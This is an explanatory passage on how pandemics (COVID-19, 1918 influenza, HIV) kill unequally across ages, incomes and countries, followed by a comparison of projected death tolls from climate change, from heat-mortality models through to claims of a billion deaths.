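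Age can explain much of this pattern. Suppose a disease infects the same share of people at every age, and kills 0.1% of infected people under 65 and 5% of those over 65. The table shows the infection fatality rate in four invented countries. In two of them, poor health care doubles the risk of death from infection at every age.

| Country | Share of people over 65 | Risk at each age | Infection fatality rate |
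|---|---|---|---|
| Young, good care | 5% | Normal | 0.35% |
| Young, poor care | 5% | Doubled | 0.69% |
| Middle-aged, poor care | 10% | Doubled | 1.18% |
| Old, good care | 20% | Normal | 1.08% |

Even with the doubled risk, the young country has a lower fatality rate than the old one. Its risk at each age would have to more than triple for its fatality rate to exceed the old country's. The worst-off countries are in between, with a fair number of old people but without the hospitals to treat them.

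The real risk from COVID-19 rose even more steeply with age. According to *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a review of the virus's epidemiology, the virus killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 1.4% of those aged 65 and 15% of those aged 85. Differences in the ages of the population and of the people infected accounted for about 90% of the variation in fatality between places. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) predicted fatality rates in 21 world regions from each region's mix of ages, sexes and existing illnesses. The predictions ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

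Ghisolfi and colleagues treated their figures for poor countries as minimums, because they had taken the underlying risks from countries with advanced health systems. Later evidence supports this. In *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues (2022) found that an infected person in a developing country was roughly twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. Overall infection fatality rates were similar because developing countries had younger populations. But Levin and colleagues concluded that the burden was far higher in developing countries, because more middle-aged and older people caught the virus than in rich countries and fewer could get adequate care.

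Age probably doesn't fully explain the middle-income peak. Nenoff and colleagues measured excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths. Older populations have more expected deaths, so this measure already adjusts for part of the difference in age. The adjustment is imperfect because many of the expected deaths in the poorest countries are of young children, whom COVID-19 rarely killed.

### Did the poorest countries simply miss their dead?

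Many poor countries record only a small share of deaths, so their excess mortality may only appear low. Researchers have tried to fill the gap by counting new graves in satellite images of Yemen and Somalia, and by collecting Syrian death notices from Facebook. In *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* (2024), Gmanyami, Quentin and colleagues reviewed 24 such studies and combined results from ten countries. They calculated that people there were 65% more likely to die during the pandemic than before it.

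That figure is unreliable. A single estimate for India supplied about 87% of the excess deaths. Its baseline was only 1.1 expected deaths per 1,000 people, when India normally has six or seven a year, so it must cover a short period or only some of the deaths. The Indonesian data imply that deaths fell by 95%, which is not credible.

Better evidence comes from places where fieldworkers visit every household. Kagoye, Mangya and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic inequalities in all-cause mortality*, used records from nine villages near the city of Mwanza, with about 55,000 residents. The death rate there fell from 5.9 per 1,000 before the pandemic to 5.4 in 2020 and 5.5 in 2021. They note similar results from Gambia and rural Kenya. Low excess mortality in parts of rural Africa therefore seems to be real, but we can infer little from it about large African cities, where the virus could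 spread more easily.

### Income and development

Among richer countries, where the data are better, those with higher incomes tended to have lower excess mortality. Across the 32 mostly rich countries that *Covid-19 related excess mortality* examined, income per head had a rank correlation of −0.69 with age-adjusted excess mortality from 2020 to 2022. (A value of −1 would mean that the richer of any two countries always had the lower excess.) The relationship was clear among the poorer half of these countries but disappeared among the richer half. Adjusting to a standard European mix of ages made a large difference for some countries, lowering Italy's excess mortality by about a quarter.

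Income per head is only one part of a country's development. Nenoff and colleagues condensed hundreds of economic and social indicators into ten dimensions and combined them with data on infections, vaccination and health. Their model explained about half of the variation in excess mortality. Germany and Russia, for example, reported similar numbers of cases per head, but in 2021 Germany had 14% more deaths than expected and Russia had 46% more. Brazil reported fewer cases than the United States that year, but had 33% more deaths than expected, compared with 15% in the United States.

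These pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because reported cases depend on testing. If Russia missed more infections than Germany did, part of the difference in deaths came from Russia having a larger epidemic. The dimensions are also hard to interpret. One that predicted deaths well mainly separates former Soviet countries from service-based economies, which helps show where the problem is but not what causes it.

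In the COVID-19 pandemic, emerging economies had higher excess mortality than advanced ones in 2020 and 2021, but there was no consistent difference from 2022 to 2024. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) report this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 59 countries. By 2022, vaccines had reached more countries, and many people had some immunity from infection. The study leaves out most of the world's poorest countries, so it can't show whether the difference disappeared there too.

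Jang and colleagues also subtracted officially reported COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths. In 2020 and 2021, a typical excess of about 10% remained in emerging economies, but almost none remained in advanced economies. They attribute the remainder to disrupted health care and other indirect effects, though some of it was probably undiagnosed COVID-19.

Countries that had scored well on an index of pandemic preparedness had fewer excess deaths in the first two years. But when Jang and colleagues compared countries at a similar stage of development, the link mostly disappeared. The index may have measured wealth and competent government more than specific preparations for a pandemic.

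### Jobs, homes and health within countries

Differences in infection are easiest to see in surveys that test a sample of the population, because the results don't depend on who could get a test. In Brazil in mid-2020, people in the poorest fifth were more than twice as likely to have had the virus as people in the richest fifth. Indigenous people were almost five times as likely as white people to test positive. These figures come from *Breaking the inequality-pandemic cycle* (2025), the report of a Global Council convened by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency.

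Work was one reason for the difference, because people who could not do their jobs from home met more people, and those without formal contracts often had no sick pay. In Harare, residents of crowded suburbs told researchers that obeying the lockdown would mean "death due to hunger". Richer countries could pay more people to stay at home. Almost half of households in upper-middle-income countries received cash transfers, compared with 15% in low-income countries. Yet excess mortality was still higher in upper-middle-income countries, because this advantage did not offset their older populations and other problems.

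Housing also affected death rates. In England, more deprived areas had higher COVID-19 death rates, and overcrowding accounted for part of the link, since people who share a bedroom cannot isolate. UNAIDS cites evidence that damp and mould had damaged people's lungs and left them more vulnerable to the disease.

Many ethnic minorities and migrants had several of these disadvantages at once. In high-income countries, international migrants were 84% more likely than other residents to catch the virus, according to a combined analysis of studies covering 53 million people. The difference was smaller in southern Europe than in northern Europe or North America, which suggests that living and working conditions mattered more than any traits of the migrants themselves. Discrimination in health care can add to the risk after infection.

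Infection was more dangerous for people who were already ill. Hospital studies in Tanzania, for example, found that older patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were more likely to die. Where such illnesses are more common among poor people, they will die at higher rates even if the disease is equally infectious for everyone.

People with less education are more likely to die in pandemics, partly because education is linked to income and work. In Brazil, people without basic education were several times more likely to die of COVID-19 than those who had completed elementary school. Older Brazilians are less likely to have gone to school, so a comparison that didn't adjust for age would exaggerate the effect of education.

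Vaccination explains only some of the differences. In Sweden, people with lower incomes were more likely to need intensive care for COVID-19 between March 2020 and March 2022, even after researchers adjusted for vaccination. Equal access to vaccines within a country would therefore have reduced the inequality but not removed it.

Laws can also keep people with HIV from getting care. The Council's researchers found that the share of people with HIV who knew they had it was 9.9% lower in countries where sex work was a crime, and 14.8% lower where drug use was a crime. People who don't know they are infected cannot start treatment. Other differences between countries may contribute to these gaps, but fear of the police is a plausible reason to avoid a clinic.

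### How the gaps changed during COVID-19

Finland's population register links every death to the person's education. In *Inequality in life expectancy losses by education in Finland during COVID-19 pandemic*, Jdanov, Jasilionis and colleagues (2026) projected life expectancy at age 30 from trends between 2005 and 2019 and compared it with actual life expectancy. The table shows how many years each education group lost relative to the projection. Negative figures are small gains.

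| Year | Men, basic education | Men, higher education | Women, basic education | Women, higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.19 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 2021 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 2022 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

In Finland in 2020, the least educated men lost the least life expectancy, the opposite of the usual pattern. This may have had little to do with the virus, because Finland had few COVID-19 deaths that year and death rates among the oldest people with basic education were lower than projected. From 2021, the least educated lost more every year.

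Most of the gap in life expectancy between people with more and less education existed before the pandemic. In 2019, a highly educated man of 30 could expect to live 6.8 years longer than one with basic education. In 2022, the worst year, the difference was 7.2 years. For women, it rose from 5.4 years in 2019 to 6.3 in 2024. A study of 2020 alone would have missed this widening.

Moon, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Inequality in mortality according to regional deprivation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, divided South Korea's 250 districts into three groups by deprivation. In 2020 and 2021, when COVID-19 killed few Koreans, death rates did not rise consistently with deprivation there either. In 2022 the age-standardised rate reached 27 per 100,000, thirty times the 2020 rate, and was 6% higher in the most deprived districts than in the least deprived.

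The difference between Korean districts was small for COVID-19, compared with 13% for pneumonia in the same year. COVID-19 was more evenly spread across districts than an ordinary lung disease, although it still added to the absolute gap. The gradient was mostly among men in cities and almost absent in rural areas. Because each district contains both rich and poor people, this kind of study probably understates the differences between individuals.

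In the Tanzanian villages, there is little sign that COVID-19 made poverty more dangerous. The gap in death rates between the poorest and richest fifths did widen during the pandemic, from 1.6 to 2.5 per 1,000, even though fewer people died overall. But after Kagoye and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and place of residence, the poorest were 44% more likely to die than the richest before the pandemic and 41% more likely during it, and the second figure was not statistically significant.

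### Influenza in 1918 and today

Studies have found that death rates in the 1918 influenza pandemic differed by class, contrary to what many historians thought between about 1970 and 2000. The literature review *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* reports that the Norwegian demographer Svenn-Erik Mamelund found death rates 49% higher in the most deprived class than in the most advantaged. In the United States, cities with the most illiterate residents had 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than cities with the fewest.

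Housing may have mattered more than occupation. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* describes a study of 250 influenza deaths in two Oslo parishes, in which apartment size and parish predicted whether a person died, but occupational class did not. In Chicago, death rates were lower in neighbourhoods where more people owned their homes but also, surprisingly, in those with more unemployment.

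Illness followed a different pattern from death. *1918 pandemic morbidity* found that the first wave made more poor people ill, while the second made more rich people ill. Infection in the first wave may have left many poor people with some immunity. If so, a study of a single wave could give the wrong answer about who suffered most, just as a study of Finland in 2020 would.

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues used death records from 1918 to 1920 to estimate where a similar flu virus would have killed people in 2004. Death rates in the earlier pandemic varied more than 30-fold between countries and tended to be higher where incomes were lower. Based on that relationship, they projected 62 million deaths, with a range of 51 to 81 million. About 96% of the deaths would be in poorer countries and 86% would be among people under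 45, as NEJM Clinician reported.

This toll is far more unequal than that of COVID-19, partly because of the victims' ages. A young population gives a country little protection against a disease that kills young adults. If the invented disease above killed 1% of infected people at every age with good care and 2% with poor care, the country with poor care would lose twice the share of its infected people that the other country lost, however young its residents were.

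The projection depends on income having the same effect now as it did a century ago. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said it implies that death rates in rich countries would be only a third of those in 1918, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". If he is right, rich countries would have more than 4% of the deaths. He also noted that 35 million people were living with HIV, which did not exist in 1918, and nobody knows how they would fare in a pandemic.

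### Deaths from unequal access to vaccines

Six months after regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines, high-income countries had 90% of the doses they needed for health workers and people over 65. Low-income countries had 12%, according to UNAIDS. By the end of 2021, some countries had vaccinated more than 90% of adults, while others had vaccinated less than 2%.

Researchers estimate how vaccine supply affected the number of deaths by fitting a model to the actual epidemic, then running it again with a different supply. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues did this for 185 countries in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022). They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. About 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating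 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) considered a larger change, in which rich countries gave up some of their doses. In their model of 152 countries, sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths, a figure that UNAIDS also uses. Infections would have risen in the countries that gave doses away, but those countries could have limited the increase by lifting restrictions more slowly.

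Sharing vaccines helps largely because the risk of death rises steeply with age. At the fatality rates given above, an infected person of 85 was about 1,500 times as likely to die as one of 25. Rich countries were vaccinating healthy young adults while many old people elsewhere had no vaccine, so sending a dose to a poor country could save lives even though poor countries have fewer old people.

Vaccine delays also led to more deaths in poorer countries. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled 20 of these countries in the first months of vaccination. It estimated that 54% to 94% of their deaths in that period would have been averted if they had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did. Receiving the same number of doses earlier would have averted 6% to 50%.

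All of these results assume that clinics could have delivered the extra doses and that people would have accepted them, so the estimates are probably somewhat high. Even the estimate of 1.3 million deaths is only about one in fifteen of the roughly 20 million pandemic deaths. Unequal vaccine supply caused many deaths, but it can't explain the differences between countries in 2020, when almost nobody had a vaccine.

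UNAIDS also suggests that more equal vaccination might have changed the course of the Delta variant, since India had vaccinated only 2% of its people when the threat became clear in March 2021. More doses might have slowed Delta's spread, but they could not have prevented it from emerging, because the earliest known samples date from October 2020, before mass vaccination began.

Unequal access was probably deadlier with HIV. American regulators approved the first effective combination of drugs in December 1995, but large-scale treatment in Africa began only in 2003. By June 2005, about a million people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving treatment, or 2.5% of those with HIV. UNAIDS attributes millions of deaths to the delay. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is partly an attempt to prevent another such delay.

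### Do inequality and pandemics feed each other?

The Global Council claims that outbreaks spread further and kill more people in unequal countries because more people there have crowded homes and insecure jobs, and there is less trust between citizens and government. It argues that pandemics then widen inequality and leave these countries more vulnerable to the next one. Part of the background evidence comes from *Inequalities, Pandemics and Social Protection* (Castedo, Marmot and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 1,500 sources covering COVID-19, HIV, influenza and other diseases.

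The Council's main statistical test measures inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). The Council compared 217 countries for HIV and 151 for COVID-19, adjusting for national income, health spending, region and how well the state functions. More unequal countries had more HIV infections and more AIDS deaths, both inside and outside Africa. They also had higher excess mortality during COVID-19, although the result for Africa alone was not statistically significant. Inequality still predicted deaths after adjusting for the share of people living on less than $3 a day.

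Other evidence is mixed. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* found almost no correlation between the Gini index and age-adjusted excess deaths (0.11, not significant). Its sample of 32 countries was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but large enough to show a strong link with average income. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) compared New York with several other cities and countries, and found that infected people under 65 were more likely to die in places with lower incomes and more inequality.

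The Council acknowledges that its results are associations. An unequal country can have more deaths simply because it has more poor people. For example, if a pandemic kills 4 in 1,000 people on low incomes, 2 in 1,000 on middle incomes and 1.5 in 1,000 on high incomes, a country where everyone has a middle income has 2 deaths per 1,000 people. A country with the same average income, but where half the people are poor and half are rich, has 2.75. Inequality has no separate effect in this example, because each person's risk depends only on their own income. Adjusting for extreme poverty only partly solves this problem, because many people living on more than $3 a day are still poor enough to live in crowded homes.

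Reducing poverty would save lives whether or not inequality itself does harm. If the Council is right that it does, for instance by eroding trust, taking money from the very rich would also help, even if the poor received none of it. The evidence for that is much weaker.

Inequality could also be partly a result of HIV, because the epidemic has lasted more than 40 years, long enough for illness and lost wages to have made some countries more unequal. Other factors may also have contributed to both. In southern Africa, for example, the migrant labour system under colonial and apartheid rule probably increased both inequality and the spread of HIV.

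HIV also provides some evidence that unequal outcomes are avoidable. The Council's researchers compared informal settlements with other neighbourhoods in 222 cities. HIV was generally more common in the settlements, but it was no more common there in Senegal, and it was less common there in Lesotho and Zimbabwe. The Council credits strong HIV programmes for these exceptions. It may well be right, but the share of people living with HIV is a poor measure of success because it rises when treatment keeps patients alive.

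Inequality and pandemics can form a self-reinforcing cycle only if each affects the other strongly enough for one pandemic to make the next noticeably worse. In the Council's chart of American states, a state with a Gini index 0.01 higher had about 9 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in 2020, when a typical state had roughly 85. Even if inequality caused that whole difference, and a pandemic raised the Gini index by as much as 0.01, the next pandemic would kill only about a tenth more people.

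## How many deaths would severe climate change cause, and where?

Climate change would kill people more gradually than a nuclear war or a pandemic, and mostly through illnesses that already exist. Projections range from about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 to about 7 million a year in 2100 if emissions are very high. Most of these deaths would be in hot, poor countries, while some cold places would probably have fewer deaths than without warming. Some writers expect a billion deaths or more, but nobody has modelled how so many people would die.

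Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. These are central estimates, so the same emissions could cause more warming or less. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in UNEP's lowest scenario, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. That scenario requires emissions to fall by 45% by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%.

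### How heat kills

The body constantly produces heat and has to get rid of it. In hot weather the heart pumps more blood to the skin, and sweat cools the skin as it evaporates. The extra work can kill someone with a weak heart, and dehydration from sweating can damage the kidneys. If the body still gains heat faster than it loses it, its core temperature rises. Above about 40°C the brain and other organs begin to fail, a condition called heatstroke that can kill within hours.

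Heat causes far more deaths from heart, lung or kidney disease on days that are hot but not extreme than it does from heatstroke. The death certificates for these disease deaths seldom mention the weather.

Humid heat is more dangerous than dry heat because sweat evaporates more slowly in damp air. Wet-bulb temperature, which reflects this, is the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb. It is close to the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. In saturated air it equals the ordinary air temperature, and in drier air it is lower. At 40°C and 50% humidity, it is about 31°C.

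In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that nobody could survive six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Skin is usually about 35°C, so even a healthy person resting in the shade could not lose heat in such air.

Physiologists have since tested volunteers in climate chambers, raising the heat or humidity in steps until core temperature starts to climb steadily instead of levelling off. The climb often starts at a wet-bulb temperature of only 30 to 31°C, according to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review of the research. The 35°C limit assumed almost perfect evaporation, but the volunteers wore clothes, moved about a little and had ordinary indoor airflow, so less of their sweat evaporated.

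The lower figure dates back to at least 1905, when *The Influence of High Air-Temperatures* described experiments in which body temperature began to rise at a wet-bulb temperature of about 88°F (31°C) in still air. In one trial, body temperature was still rising after two and three-quarter hours.

The wet-bulb temperature limit varies with conditions, however. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* simulated people doing minimal daily activity for six hours. The wet-bulb temperature at which their core temperature reached 38°C was 33.3°C in warm, humid air but only 20.9°C in the hottest, driest air. Very hot air heats the body directly, and people can't sweat fast enough to compensate. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that older people had lower limits in every combination of heat and humidity it tested.

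A core temperature of 38°C is not fatal, and people can survive above these limits for a while. The experiments therefore show where prolonged heat becomes dangerous, but not how many people it would kill.

### From a temperature curve to a death toll

To estimate how many deaths severe climate change would cause, researchers first compare records of deaths with records of temperature. The death rate is usually lowest at some mild temperature and higher on colder and hotter days, so a curve of death rate against temperature is roughly U-shaped. Researchers then project deaths by applying this curve to the temperatures that climate models predict.

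Suppose that each hot day in a city causes 10 extra deaths, and each cold day causes 8. The table shows what happens if warming doubles the number of hot days and reduces the number of cold days, and if air conditioning halves the risk on hot days.

| | Hot days | Cold days | Heat deaths | Cold deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's climate | 20 | 60 | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| Warmer climate | 40 | 35 | 400 | 280 | 680 |
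| Today's climate, air conditioning | 20 | 60 | 100 | 480 | 580 |
| Warmer climate, air conditioning | 40 | 35 | 200 | 280 | 480 |

Without air conditioning, warming doubles the heat deaths in this city but leaves the total unchanged. With air conditioning, warming lowers the total by 100 relative to the correct baseline, which is the same city with air conditioning and today's climate. A tropical city with no cold days would have the additional heat deaths but no reduction in cold deaths to offset them.

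Cold currently kills more people than heat. In 2021 Qi Zhao and colleagues attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold and 490,000 to heat. But most cold deaths occur on moderately cold days, and some are due to winter infections that might not become rarer in a warmer climate. Projections that subtract avoided cold deaths from additional heat deaths may therefore subtract too many.

### How income and adaptation change the projections

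The most detailed global projection comes from Carleton, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. They matched death records from regions within 40 countries to local weather, separately for children under five, people aged 5 to 64 and people over 64. They compared each region with itself in hotter and cooler years, which kept permanent differences between places, such as hospital quality, from distorting the estimated effect of heat.

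Among people over 64, a day at 35°C caused about 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 than a day at 20°C. The effect was much smaller in younger people. It was also smaller in richer regions, where more people can pay for cooling and medical care, and in regions where people were used to heat. Carleton and colleagues used the patterns for income and climate to predict a curve relating temperature to death rates for each of 24,378 regions covering the world, and to flatten the curves as regions became richer or hotter.

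In the study's high-emissions scenario, which leads to more than 4°C of warming, climate change would cause 221 additional deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if nothing made people less vulnerable to heat. Rising incomes would reduce this to 104, and adaptation to a hotter climate would reduce it further to 73. In a world of 10 billion people, that is 7.3 million deaths a year. These figures are net of the cold deaths that warming would prevent.

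Adaptation also costs money. Nobody has complete records of this spending, so the team inferred it by assuming that people protect themselves until further protection is no longer worth its price. The cost was equivalent to another 12 deaths per 100,000, for a total of 85. With moderate emissions, the total was 14.

The results vary greatly between places. In the high-emissions scenario, Accra in Ghana would have about 160 more deaths per 100,000 people each year, while Oslo would have about 230 fewer. Climate change would burden rich countries mostly with spending on adaptation and poor countries mostly with deaths.

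The projection is weakest for the places where it predicts the most harm. None of the 40 countries is in sub-Saharan Africa, so the curves for that region are based on patterns from other regions. If African incomes grow more slowly than the scenario assumes, or if power cuts stop air conditioners from working, the death toll there could be much higher. Carleton and colleagues also put the damage from deaths caused by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide at $36.6, but the middle half of their estimates ran from −$7.8 to $73.0. More than a quarter of the estimates were therefore negative, meaning that the additional tonne had a net benefit by this measure.

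Gains in Europe are also uncertain. Heat killed about 62,000 people there in 2024, according to PIK's *New Lancet Europe report shows increase in heat‑attributable deaths* (2026). That figure leaves out the effect of milder winters, so it doesn't contradict a projected fall in total deaths. But in 2025 Pierre Masselot and colleagues projected that heat deaths in 854 European cities would rise by more than cold deaths would fall. They estimated that high emissions without further adaptation would cause 2.3 million additional deaths by 2099, mostly in the south, though Scandinavia could still benefit.

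### Why the totals differ

In 2021 the economist R. Daniel Bressler calculated how many deaths each additional tonne of carbon dioxide would cause, which he called the mortality cost of carbon. He added deaths to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, using a curve fitted to earlier studies of temperature and mortality. In his baseline scenario the world warms by about 4.1°C by 2100, and this causes 83 million additional deaths by then.

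Bressler estimated that 4,434 additional tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one death by 2100, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. At that rate, a million tonnes would cause about 226 deaths. In his low estimate, the emissions would prevent more deaths from cold than they would cause from heat.

WHO's best-known projection, from 2014, is that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. The projection for 2030 includes 95,000 deaths from undernutrition in children, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat in older people.

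The newest heat figures come from the *2026 Report* of the Lancet Countdown, a research collaboration. Killick (2026), in *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality*, estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people in 2023 and attributes 71.5% of those deaths to climate change. That is about 508,000 deaths, or 13 times the number of heat deaths that WHO projected for 2030.

| Estimate | Deaths from climate change | Period | Causes included |
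|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 250,000 a year | 2030–50 | Heat in older people, child undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea |
| Killick | 508,000 | 2023 | Heat |
| Bressler | 83 million in total | 2020–2100 | Heat, minus avoided cold deaths |
| Carleton and colleagues | About 7 million a year | 2100 | Heat, minus avoided cold deaths |

WHO's heat figure is low partly because it covers only people over 65 and assumes that they partly adapt. It also compares 2030 with the climate of 1961 to 1990, which had already warmed a little. The Countdown covers all ages and compares 2023 with a climate without human-caused warming. It keeps each country's temperature curve fixed over time, which Killick warns could overstate heat deaths if people have adapted.

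The Countdown's own figures are not comparable from year to year either. An earlier edition estimated 546,000 heat deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, according to SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data*. Some of the rise to 710,000 is real, because 2023 was exceptionally hot, but the Countdown also switched to a new model based on deaths in 129 countries.

The share of heat deaths due to climate change is less certain than a figure of 71.5% suggests. In 2021, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues estimated it at 37%, using data from 1991 to 2018, when the world was cooler. The share is sensitive to small changes in temperature because many hot days are only slightly above the temperature at which fewest people die. Without a degree or so of warming, those days would no longer count as hot.

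These totals can differ without any being wrong. The Countdown's estimate is the most relevant to deaths that warming causes now, though it leaves out deaths from cold. Carleton and colleagues' estimate is the best guide to temperature-related deaths late in the century. WHO's estimate is the only one in the table that includes hunger and infections, but it is now old.

### Hunger, infections, floods and displacement

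Heat and drought reduce harvests, which raises food prices. WHO projected that child deaths from undernutrition would fall between 2030 and 2050 even with climate change, because it assumed that poor countries would become richer. If their economies grew more slowly, considerably more children would die.

Climate change can also kill people who don't starve, by worsening their diets. In 2016 Marco Springmann and colleagues projected about 529,000 additional deaths in 2050 from changes in diet under high emissions. Twice as many of these deaths would come from eating less fruit and vegetables as from being underweight. Higher carbon dioxide levels also reduce the protein, iron and zinc in staple crops. Matthew Smith and Samuel Myers estimated in 2018 that this could leave 175 million more people short of zinc by 2050, which would weaken their resistance to infection.

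Warming changes where mosquitoes can spread disease. Malaria spreads best at about 25°C and dengue at about 29°C, so malaria could move into the highlands of East Africa while parts of West Africa become too hot for it. Dengue would spread more in many of the places that become too hot for malaria. But bed nets, drugs and clinics affect malaria deaths far more than temperature does, and projections depend heavily on what researchers assume about these measures.

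Death tolls from floods and storms are harder to project, because they can depend more on preparation than on the weather. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, but warnings and shelters have since kept the toll from similar storms far lower. WHO's projection includes coastal flooding but not river flooding. Most models also leave out deaths in the months and years after a storm.

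Researchers have not worked out how many people would die as a result of displacement. The World Bank projected in 2021 that climate change could make up to 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050. Some would be safer after moving, but others would end up in crowded settlements with dirty water and no clinic. The death totals also leave out war and economic collapse, so the mortality models are most complete for a world in which governments and markets continue to work.

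### Warming above 3°C and other extreme cases

Sherwood and Huber thought it would take 5 to 7°C of global warming for wet-bulb temperatures to exceed 35°C every year somewhere on Earth. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that later models suggested 3 to 4°C could be enough in parts of South Asia and around the Persian Gulf. A much larger area would exceed the lower limit found in the chamber experiments. Wet-bulb temperatures in parts of Pakistan and the Gulf already exceed 31°C for hours at a time.

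At such temperatures the statistical curves become unreliable, because they are based on conditions that people have already experienced. Deaths might rise much faster once a whole city, including its healthy young adults, could not cool down without electricity. However, almost everyone in some very hot, rich cities already lives and works in air-conditioned buildings.

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. If it collapsed, winters there could be many degrees colder, and the tropical rain belt would shift south, away from parts of the Sahel that depend on it. The UN's climate panel concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that the circulation would not collapse before 2100. Several later studies have put the risk higher.

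Paul Ritchie and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would reduce the share of Britain's land suitable for crops from 32% to 7%, mainly because of drought. Irrigation could prevent much of that loss, but at a high cost. No one has produced a credible global death toll for a collapse. Carleton and colleagues took their temperatures from climate models in which the circulation weakens but survives, so a collapse could cancel the benefit they projected for places like Oslo.

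Simultaneous harvest failures are easier to quantify. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine supply most of the world's maize exports. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their crop in the same year is close to zero now, but would rise to 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. They assumed that farmers would keep growing the same varieties in the same places. Farmers would have decades to adapt, unlike after a nuclear war, but importers could still face shortages when exporters were also short of maize and had banned sales abroad.

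### Neglected worst cases

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers pay too little attention to outcomes like these. Part of their evidence came from Florian Jehn and colleagues, who counted how often the UN climate panel's reports mention different levels of warming. Warming of 3°C or more appeared much less often than its probability would justify.

Kemp's team thought that famine, extreme weather, war and infectious disease would be the main ways climate change could kill on a very large scale. They were most concerned about cascades. In one, a drought raises food prices, the high prices bring down a government, and the resulting war blocks aid. They also pointed out that, with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

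They proposed a research programme to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but made no estimate themselves. They argued that an outcome this bad shouldn't be ignored just because its probability is small or unknown.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already overuses extreme scenarios, because thousands of studies assume emissions that now look implausible. Many studies do use a very high-emissions scenario, but most project one effect at a time, such as maize yields or river flow, and few examine what would happen to a society that suffered several at once. Warming above 3°C also doesn't require implausible emissions, since UNEP's central estimate for warming under current policies is 2.8°C.

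### Would a billion people die?

The best-known estimate of a billion deaths is the "1,000-tonne rule", which Richard Parncutt proposed in 2019 and developed with Joshua Pearce in 2023. It holds that burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one future death. The derivation is short:

1 trillion tonnes of carbon ÷ 1 billion deaths = 1,000 tonnes per death

Burning about a trillion tonnes of carbon would warm the world by 2°C. Parncutt's figure of a billion deaths, spread over a century or more, is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Given the likely effects on food, water and conflict, Parncutt considered 100 million deaths too few and 10 billion too many, and chose the round number between them. The rule of one death per 1,000 tonnes comes from dividing the tonnes by the deaths, so it can't also be evidence for the billion deaths.

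Bressler's result supports the rule less than it seems to. His 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide contain about 1,200 tonnes of carbon, because each tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns. But his rate is for one additional tonne emitted in 2020, not an average for all emissions. That tonne has 80 years to do harm, in a world where each further degree of warming is deadlier than the last. His total, for twice as much warming, is 83 million deaths by 2100.

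If annual deaths in Carleton and colleagues' projection rose in a straight line from zero in 2020 to 7.3 million in 2100, they would add up to about 290 million, which is also less than a billion. The projection's actual total would probably be smaller because most of the increase comes late.

In 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, published a risk table that paired 2°C of warming by 2050 with more than 2 billion deaths, and 3°C with more than 4 billion. The first figure is a quarter of humanity, the threshold Kemp's team had used to define a global catastrophe. The report doesn't use a model to calculate deaths from temperature, so that figure is best read as a description of how bad a catastrophic outcome would be.

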